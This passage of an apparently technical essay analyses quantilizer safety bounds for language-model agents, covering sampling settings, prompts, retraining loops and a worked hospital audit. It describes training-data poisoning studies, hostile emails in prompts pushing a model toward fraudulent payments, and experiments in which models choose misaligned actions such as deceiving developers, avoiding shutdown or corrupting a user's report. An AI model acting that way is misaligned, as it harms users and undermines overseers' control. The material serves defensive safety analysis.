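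Counting samples avoids the sums. Each sample is one plan that a reviewer can judge, whatever its wording and tokens, so the fraction of samples in B estimates all of γ(B). Samples are also much easier to collect than records of human behaviour, and nobody has to carry them out. If three million sampled plans contained no catastrophe, we could say with 95% confidence that γ(B) is at most one in a million for that prompt. No company could collect that many decisions from its clerks in one situation. Reviewing the samples takes the most work, because a person or program has to check all three million plans for catastrophes.

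### Sharpening strings or plans

Developers often adjust a model's distribution to favour its likelier outputs, and most of these adjustments work on strings. Suppose a model responding to a customer's complaint can produce two plans. The catastrophic plan is a database command that deletes the customer's records, and it has one wording, with probability 0.01. The harmless plan is a letter of explanation with 990 wordings, each with probability 0.001. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under each of several adjustments, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

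| Adjustment | Applied to strings | Applied to plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Keep only the likeliest half | 2% | 0 |
| Square the probabilities | 9% | 0.01% |
| Raise them to the fourth power | 91% | 0.000001% |
| Give every distinct item equal weight | 0.1% | 50% |

Squaring the probabilities of strings gives different results from squaring those of whole plans, because the square of a sum isn't the sum of the squares. The deletion command has a single wording, so its square is 0.0001 either way. The squares of the letter's many wordings add up to only 0.00099, whereas the square of the whole plan's probability is 0.98. If the catastrophe also had many wordings, say 100 with a probability of 0.0001 each, squaring strings would reduce its probability to 0.1%. But destructive commands tend to be short and standard, while polite letters vary a great deal, so the unfavourable case,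 in which only the letter has many wordings, seems realistic.

Squaring the probabilities of plans isn't reliably safe either. If the 990 strings were 990 different harmless plans, the two columns would match for every adjustment. The result depends on how the designer groups strings into plans, which is the partition problem again.

Engineers sharpen distributions because doing so often improves the answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) draw whole strings with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the string's probability under the model. Summing p^α over all possible strings is infeasible, so their program repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and accepts or rejects each change by comparing probabilities. Without further training, this power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems and beat it on a set of programming tasks.

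Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can also make a majority vote less accurate. They drew eight solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. With α = 4, scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Their explanation has the same structure as the letter example. Several moderately likely solutions lead to the right answer, and one very likely solution leads to a wrong answer. Sharpening makes that one solution more likely than the others combined.

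Even a plain vote depends on what counts as the same answer. Suppose a program draws 1,000 strings in the two-plan example and carries out the most common one. The deletion command appears about ten times and each wording of the letter about once, so deletion wins in roughly nine out of ten such batches. If the program instead counts all wordings of the letter as one plan, the letter almost always wins.

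*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) groups strings by their final answer, which is part of the way to grouping them by plan. Many models write out their reasoning before a final answer. The method adds up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer, then raises that total to a power. An approximate version beat power sampling on mathematics and programming tests and ran up to 38 times faster. In the target distribution, though, answers with different wording still count as different. If the 990 strings were different lines of reasoning before one identical letter, squaring would reduce the catastrophe's probability to 0.01%, but if they were different letters, it would still rise to 9%.

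### Temperature and top-p

Lowering the temperature is a more familiar way to sharpen a model. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α and rescales at every step. Power sampling applies the same power to the probabilities of complete strings and rescales only once, so *Power-SMC* (2026) warns that the two methods usually give different distributions.

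*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) shows this with answers of two tokens. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, and after b, the two tokens are equally likely. Suppose every answer beginning with b is catastrophic, so γ(B) is 0.4. With α = 2, power sampling reduces γ(B) to 0.213, while temperature sampling reduces it to 0.308. Power sampling penalizes b more because the two answers that begin with b have a probability of only 0.2 each.

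When the model samples with a temperature, the probability of catastrophe depends on where in the text the plans diverge. In the letter example, suppose the first token determines whether the model writes the command or a version of the letter. A temperature of 1/2 squares 0.01 and 0.99, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.01%. If each of the 991 strings begins with a different token, the same temperature squares 0.01 and 990 separate values of 0.001, and the probability rises to 9%. An introductory phrase common to all the letters could change the risk by a factor of about 900.

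The exponent α also sets no fixed limit on the density ratio, unlike 1/q. Yang and colleagues show that for α close to 1, power sampling produces a KL divergence of about half of (α − 1)² times the variance of the strings' log-probabilities. With α = 1.1, a prompt with a variance of 4 gives 0.02 nats and one with a variance of 100 gives about 0.5. The same α can therefore change the distribution slightly for one prompt and much more for another.

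Top-p sampling keeps the likeliest next tokens until their total probability reaches p, and drops the rest. This can remove a catastrophe completely, but the cut-off is sensitive to small changes in the model. *TempQuant* (2026) studies models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization that is unrelated to quantilizers. Compression shifts the next-token probabilities, so top-p can drop a token from one version of a model and keep it in the other. If tests use the full model and top-p drops the first token of a deletion command, γ(B) appears to be zero. If the deployed model is the compressed version, top-p may keep that token, and then the risk is above zero and no multiple of the measured value bounds it.

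Taylor's theorem still applies after any of these adjustments, because a sharpened or truncated model is just another base distribution. The bound holds if the designer estimates γ(B) from samples drawn with the same settings she deploys. For example, an estimate of 1% at temperature 1 does not give a valid bound for a model deployed with α = 4.

### Removing duplicates

De-duplication comes after sampling, so re-estimating γ(B) doesn't correct for it. Suppose 1,000 samples contain 20 distinct plans, one of which is catastrophic and appears once. If the agent picks at random from the top tenth of the samples, which is 100 samples, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1%. If a program first removes the duplicates, the top tenth is two plans. If the catastrophic plan is one of them, the agent chooses it 50% of the time.

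Removing duplicates gives each remaining plan the same weight, so the model's frequencies affect only which plans appear. The chosen plan is still one of the N original draws, so P(B) ≤ N × γ(B) holds, but the stronger limit with the factor N/k doesn't. If γ(B) is 0.001, a batch of 1,000 contains the catastrophic plan 63% of the time. If that plan always reaches the final two, the overall risk is about 32%, against a limit of 1% with the duplicates left in. Larger batches increase the risk because they are more likely to include rare plans, which then get the same weight as common ones.

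Removing duplicates avoids paying to score the same plan 500 times, and means a manager who has to approve a plan needn't read it 500 times. A program can get both benefits by scoring each distinct plan once and counting how often it appeared. It then uses these counts to fill the top tenth, and picks a plan from it in proportion to them.

Keeping the counts also makes the bound independent of how the program recognises duplicates. Yang and colleagues list several methods in use, such as comparing final answers, running programs on tests, asking a language model, and building a graph of similar responses, which can group the same samples differently. If the program keeps the counts and merges only names for the same plan, missing some duplicates doesn't change any probabilities. It must not merge a payment to a supplier with a payment to a fraudster and then carry out whichever scores higher,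 since that is a search inside a coarse action.

### Whose behaviour the prompt selects

A base distribution built from human records has a reference class, even if the designer has to choose it. A language model's training text comes from office workers, novelists, people boasting online and computer programs, and the prompt determines how much each source contributes to the base distribution. The table gives invented figures for one prompt.

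| Kind of text | Share of continuations | Frequency of catastrophe | Contribution to γ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office correspondence | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fiction | 0.09 | 10⁻² | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Text from other programs | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 0.0009, and almost all of it comes from fiction. Best-of-100 could then cause a catastrophe up to 9% of the time. A prompt that reduced the share of fiction to 0.9% would lower this limit to about 0.9%, while one that sounded like the opening of a thriller would raise it. Disasters are far more common in novels than in clerks' actual work because they are interesting to read about. Even truthful text is a poor record of how often things happen, since few people write about routine refunds.

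RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, makes a related point about GPT-3-style models. One can treat the model as a quantilizer, but its q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, which is tiny. The reasoning follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(B given the prompt) ≤ P(B)/P(prompt)

If a prompt has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the rarity of catastrophes in text as a whole doesn't limit how often they follow that prompt. This is a worst case, and an improbable prompt isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a complaint about a blue kettle with a particular order number is also extremely improbable, but there is no reason to expect disasters after it. Still, the designer can't assume that the frequency of catastrophes for one set of prompts applies to another.

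Adding a space to the end of a prompt can lower a next-token probability by a factor of almost two million. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gave GPT-2 the proverb "In the kingdom of the blind, the one-eyed man is king" up to the third "the". GPT-2 assigned probability 0.98 to "one" with a space before it as the next token. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The tokenizer had made the extra space a separate token, which hardly ever occurs in that position in training text. Their algorithm corrects this by considering every token string that begins with the prompt's characters.

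For a service that receives many prompts, the designer can sample prompts as well as plans. The average probability of catastrophe is then at most n times the average γ(B). This average can be low even if a few prompts are very dangerous, and it is valid only while customers keep sending the same mixture of prompts. In a long task, the agent's earlier output also becomes part of the prompt. The agent in Cohen and colleagues' experiment made further silence likely in this way.

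Prompting the model for a high-scoring plan is also a poor substitute for scoring plans and selecting among them. If a designer writes "The following plan scored in the top 1%", the model continues with text that usually follows such a claim, which may be an advertisement or a story about a genius. Those continuations can be more than 100 times as likely as they were under the original prompt, whereas sampling from the top 1% of scored plans would keep that ratio to at most 100.

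### After further training

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, using human ratings or tasks that a program can check. This post-training changes γ. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) cites analyses that attribute much of the resulting improvement in reasoning to sharpening. Karan and Du describe similar evidence. Given enough attempts, base models solve more problems than the same models do after reinforcement learning, because the trained models' answers vary less.

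Less variety makes selection less useful. If 95 of 100 samples are the same plan, best-of-100 has at most six different plans to choose from. Less variety also makes the frequency of catastrophe harder to predict, because sharpening can favour either the deletion command or the letter, depending on whether it works more like the first or the second column of the table.

Post-training can also make a model safer. Teaching the model to refuse requests for passwords might lower γ(B) from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷, which would improve the bound by the same factor of 1,000. But the reason to expect a low γ(B) is then what the developers rewarded, rather than how rarely people do ruinous things. Their reward is another proxy that may omit something, so the designer has to measure the trained model itself. If training has made a catastrophe 20 times as likely, best-of-100 can make it 2,000 times as likely as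 it was under the original model.

### Settings to fix and record

The simplest method is to sample complete plans at temperature 1, without top-p, filters or de-duplication, and to select among them once. The designer may have good reasons to do otherwise, but an estimate of γ(B) applies only to the settings that produced it. The table lists what she should record with the estimate.

| Setting | What can go wrong if it changes |
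|---|---|
| Exact model version, including post-training and compression | A plan that never appeared in tests can become possible |
| Full prompt, including hidden instructions and spaces | The continuations can come from a different kind of text |
| Temperature, power α and top-p | Plans with few wordings can gain on plans with many |
| Filters, and how often samples pass them | The accepted plans can become likelier by up to 1 divided by the pass rate |
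| Maximum length | "Delete the original once you have checked the copy" can end after "Delete the original" |
| Number of samples drawn, and number kept | The limit on the density ratio changes in proportion to N/k |
| Treatment of duplicates | A plan that appeared once can count as much as one that appeared 500 times |

The first five settings determine γ, so the designer needs new samples and a new estimate of γ(B) after changing any of them. The last two determine the multiplier. She can change the number of samples and recalculate the bound without further tests, provided the program keeps the count of each plan.

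## Checking whether anyone can shift the probability of catastrophe

A record of the settings shows changes the designer makes. Other people can also influence the base distribution γ, and some would profit from a catastrophe. A fraudster who wants the correspondence program to pay him doesn't need to break into it if he can make fraudulent payments slightly more common among the plans it draws.

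### How much a small shift costs

Suppose nobody can move γ by more than δ in total variation distance, so that no event's probability changes by more than δ. The altered base distribution then gives the catastrophic event B a probability of at most γ(B) + δ, so

P(B) ≤ (γ(B) + δ)/q

with a maximum of 1 as before. If γ(B) is 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.01, the limit without tampering is 0.01%. A δ of 0.001 adds 0.001/0.01, or 10 percentage points.

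If δ is 0.001, an attacker can use all of it on B by replacing one draw in a thousand with a catastrophic action. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the same construction to prove that even a tiny shift can go entirely to failures. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) recommends total variation for checking how much errors in a probability model matter, partly because it limits the change in the average of any bounded quantity. If no action has a cost above a billion units, this δ can raise the average cost under γ by up to a million units, and the quantilizer can multiply that increase by 1/q.

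The base distribution must therefore be better protected when q is smaller. Suppose the designer tolerates a probability of catastrophe of 0.001. Then γ(B) + δ can be at most 0.001 × q. If γ(B) is 10⁻⁶, she can allow a δ of 99 in a million at q = 0.1, 9 in a million at q = 0.01, and zero at q = 0.001.

For text, the full distance is often too strict. If a model starts every email with "Dear" instead of "Hello", the distance is close to 1, although γ(B) may not have changed. The designer can instead let δ be the largest increase that anyone could cause in γ(B), since the formula uses nothing else.

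Someone who tampers with the proxy utility U can't raise this limit, but they can make the agent reach it by ranking all of B at the top.

### Whoever writes the list or the prompt

Adding one catastrophic entry to a list of 1,000 equally weighted options gives that entry a probability of about 0.001. At q = 0.01, each such entry raises the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points. Making copies share one option's weight would prevent this, unless the person adding entries can also make them look different. The sign of such tampering is that an option and its copies together become more likely than the option was alone.

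A language model's prompt often includes text from outsiders, such as an email it has to answer. One hostile email might raise γ(B) from 10⁻⁶ to nearly 1 for that prompt. If one email in a thousand is like this, the average γ(B) rises by about 0.001, and at q = 0.01 the formula would allow the probability of catastrophe to rise by 10 percentage points. The real average increase is at most 0.1 points, because the program makes a separate choice for each email and the probability of catastrophe can't exceed 1 for any of them. If γ(B) instead rose by 0.001 for every email, the increase could be the full 10 points. The 0.1-point limit also depends on hostile emails staying rare, and a fraudster can send more of them.

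Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitators requires an unprecedented event. Someone who controls part of the prompt can also supply such an event deliberately, so the agent doesn't have to wait for one.

The designer can look for such effects by drawing plans for the same request with and without the outside text and comparing how often B occurs. This test covers only the kinds of hostile text that she thinks to try.

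### Whoever writes the training text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that someone who writes a tiny fraction of the training text can shift a model's behaviour by far more than that fraction. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The training text included a few documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment with another planted behaviour, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

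A designer who used that share as δ would add only 0.016 percentage points to the limit at q = 0.01, yet the models' ordinary output broke down when the phrase appeared. Sampling three million plans from ordinary prompts probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the models behaved normally without the phrase.

Gibberish is a mild harm. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also says the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into the training data at all.

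In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues examined that difficulty in simulations and concluded that some text added by outsiders to other people's web pages would survive the usual cleaning. They then trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, one planted token in 100,000 raised the share of test cases in which the model preferred that company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the increase was smaller, from 51.3% to 53.6%.

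A raw pretrained model, the simplest source of γ, is therefore more exposed to this kind of tampering than the same model after further training. However, the 11-point shift doesn't measure δ, because the test records only which of two answers the model gives the higher probability, and a small change in probability can reverse a close comparison.

The result may also not carry over between versions of a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which planted behaviour survived later safety training. In its own experiments with corrupted text, a model's sensitivity changed during training.

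### Stories about misbehaving AI

Training text can also shift a model when nobody intends harm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems changes how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them questions with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

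| Training text | Scenarios that the added text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With about 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With about 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Evidence is mixed on whether stories about bad AI make models worse. Removing text about AI helped, but adding more stories of misbehaviour had a small effect in the scenarios those stories covered and none elsewhere. After post-training, the model trained on the added stories chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

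Good examples had a much larger effect, and most of it survived post-training. A developer could use such examples to lower γ(B), and most of the benefit came from text added in the last tenth of the base model's training. But whoever chooses 1% of the training text can also change the rate of some choices by 36 percentage points. The questions were designed to make the misaligned action tempting, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model would cause harm in practice.

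### When the outputs train the next model

The quantilizer itself can shift γ if engineers train the next base model on its actions. If they train on nothing else and q is 0.1, each round can multiply γ(B) by 10, so five rounds can raise it from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1. A quantilizer that samples from the fifth retrained model could then cause a catastrophe every time.

Each round stays within its own bound, but if the scores stay the same, taking the top tenth five times in a row is equivalent to quantilizing once with q = 0.00001. The probability of catastrophe won't necessarily grow this way, since 10,000 records from the first round have only about a 10% chance of containing a catastrophe that occurs once in 100,000 decisions. Staff may also notice a catastrophe and remove it from the records. The loop is more dangerous for harms that people overlook, such as a leak of customer data that nobody traces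 back to the program.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar loop. A user picks one of K outputs, favouring those with higher scores, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. As in best-of-n sampling, no output becomes more than K times as likely in one round, but if the model trains only on chosen outputs, it converges on the highest-scoring ones over many rounds. If chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data and the rest always comes from the original source, the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of that source, however many rounds there are.

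The same reasoning limits γ(B) for a quantilizer, with 1/q in place of K. Let s be the fraction of the new training data that comes from the quantilizer's own outputs, and let m be the factor by which γ(B) has grown so far. After the next round, this factor is at most (1 − s) + (s/q) × m. If s is below q, the factor never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − s/q). The table starts from γ(B) = 10⁻⁶ with q = 0.1 and assumes each model learns its training mixture perfectly.

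| Share of own outputs | Limit on γ(B) after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0035 |
| 100% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |

Selection can also change things that the score doesn't measure. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly trained an image model on the pictures that a classifier recognized most confidently. The score didn't favour any kind of object, but some kinds became much more common than others. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even.

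*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies the loop when someone also tampers with the preferences that determine which outputs are selected. For a quantilizer, this tampering can't raise the limit for any round, but it lets the attacker choose which rare behaviour becomes more common.

A company can count its own outputs, but it can't easily tell how much of the web comes from other AI systems. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages a crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the sites best connected to other important sites and 27.5% on the worst connected.

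The 10% threshold for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 doesn't apply directly to these figures, because the text comes from many systems with different goals and some of it is human writing that a model only edited. Still, a model trained on the recent web imitates other models as well as people. A designer who wants human behaviour could give more weight to pages from before 2022, when the estimated share of AI text was low.

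### Quantilizing over the user's own behaviour

An agent might also manipulate the person who judges its work. Kosoy considers an assistant that works for a while, after which the user reports how likely they think a longer plan is to succeed. The assistant's proxy utility is this estimate, which it could raise by helping with the plan or by corrupting the report, for instance by deceiving the user.

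She responds by using the user's own policy (what they would do without the assistant) as the base distribution. If the user alone would end up with a corrupted report with probability ε, a quantilizer does so with probability at most ε/q. If ε is one in 10,000 and q is 0.01, the limit is 1%.

Kosoy offers this only as proof that a suitable strategy exists. Her proposed assistant would maximize expected utility under a constraint against harming the user's prospects, and it might find a better strategy than quantilizing.

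One objection is that the user's policy may be too narrow, since the assistant can do only what the user might have done. Kosoy accepts this limit for the sake of safety. Even if the user had some tiny chance of taking every possible action, it wouldn't help much, because a brilliant plan that the user would carry out with probability 10⁻¹² has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. An assistant that could assume its user was roughly rational might do more.

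Strangers can't alter the user's own policy as easily as a web page, but a fraudster can raise ε directly by deceiving the user. The assistant can also change the user's habits over months. If it keeps updating its model of the user, those changed habits enter the next base distribution, which creates another retraining loop. The designer could compare the user's later behavior with a record of how the user behaved before the assistant arrived.

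### An audit in five steps

The steps below go from the quickest test to the slowest. The allowed base mass is the highest γ(B) that keeps P(B) within the designer's tolerance.

| Step | Result that voids the bound |
|---|---|
| 1. Duplicate an option | The option and its copies together become more likely, and outsiders can add entries |
| 2. Re-word the menu | Any wording that could appear in use may push γ(B) above the allowed base mass |
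| 3. Change the sampler settings | The tested settings differ from those in use, or someone can change them without a new test |
| 4. Vary the reference class | Any group of requests that the system will receive may push γ(B) above the allowed base mass |
| 5. Trace the data | The system's own outputs make up a share of q or more of the new training data, or nobody can establish who could have planted text in it |

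A hypothetical hospital uses a pretrained language model to handle emails from suppliers. The prompt contains the email and a menu of twelve kinds of action. The model writes 1,000 complete plans and the program picks one of the best 100 at random, so no event becomes more than 10 times as likely. The catastrophe, B, is a payment to a fraudster. Reviewers found no such payment in 300,000 plans, so the hospital is 95% confident that γ(B) is at most 10⁻⁵ and claims that the probability of B is at most 10⁻⁴ per email. It would tolerate a probability of 0.001, so the allowed base mass is 10⁻⁴.

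For the first step, an auditor lists "change a supplier's bank details" under two names. Fraudulent payments are too rare to count in a quick test, so she counts all changes of bank details, which usually come before them. Their share rises from 0.2% of plans to 0.35%, and with ten names it reaches 1.4%. If fraud rises in proportion, γ(B) could be seven times as high. That is still within the allowance, but suppliers can add any number of entries through an ordering website, so the bound does not hold until the hospital fixes the menu.

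For the second, she borrows a method from Tice and colleagues, who asked every question in eight formats by combining four small wording changes with both answer orders. They reported the average, but she needs the worst case for a safety audit. She draws 30,000 plans for each of eight versions of the menu. Seven versions produce no fraudulent payments, which just meets the allowance. The eighth, with bank details at the top, produces two, so γ(B) could be as high as 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the bound fails. The average fraud rate observed across all eight versions is below 10⁻⁵, so reporting only the average would have hidden the failure. The hospital chooses one of the seven versions that passed.

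At the third step, the auditor discovers that the original tests used top-p sampling, which the working program switches off, so the estimate of γ(B) doesn't apply. The hospital draws another 300,000 plans with the chosen menu and the real settings, and again finds no fraudulent payments.

In the fourth step, the hospital tests requests from new suppliers, urgent requests and requests at the end of the financial year, all of which pass. Then the security staff write emails as a fraudster might, and 40 of 2,000 plans pay the fraudster. γ(B) is therefore about 2% and the limit about 20%. The bound doesn't hold for emails from strangers, so the hospital sends those to a member of staff. It also checks the identity of known suppliers, because a fraudster could take over one of their accounts.

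The last step reveals a plan to retrain the model every three months on records, 60% of which are its own approved plans. By the formula for retraining, γ(B) could grow by a factor of 6.4 in the first round and 39 by the second, which would take the limit to about 0.004. The hospital reduces the share to 5%, so γ(B) can roughly double at most.

The auditor also asks the model's vendor about the original training text. Graf and colleagues suggest precautions such as treating readers' comments separately from the main text of a page and comparing copies of the page from different dates. The vendor took none of them and can't establish who could have planted text, so the last step fails. The hospital can state a limit of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ only by assuming that nobody planted a hidden behaviour, which it can't test. It could also have the payment software refuse any account that isn't in the supplier's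 file, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how the model was trained.
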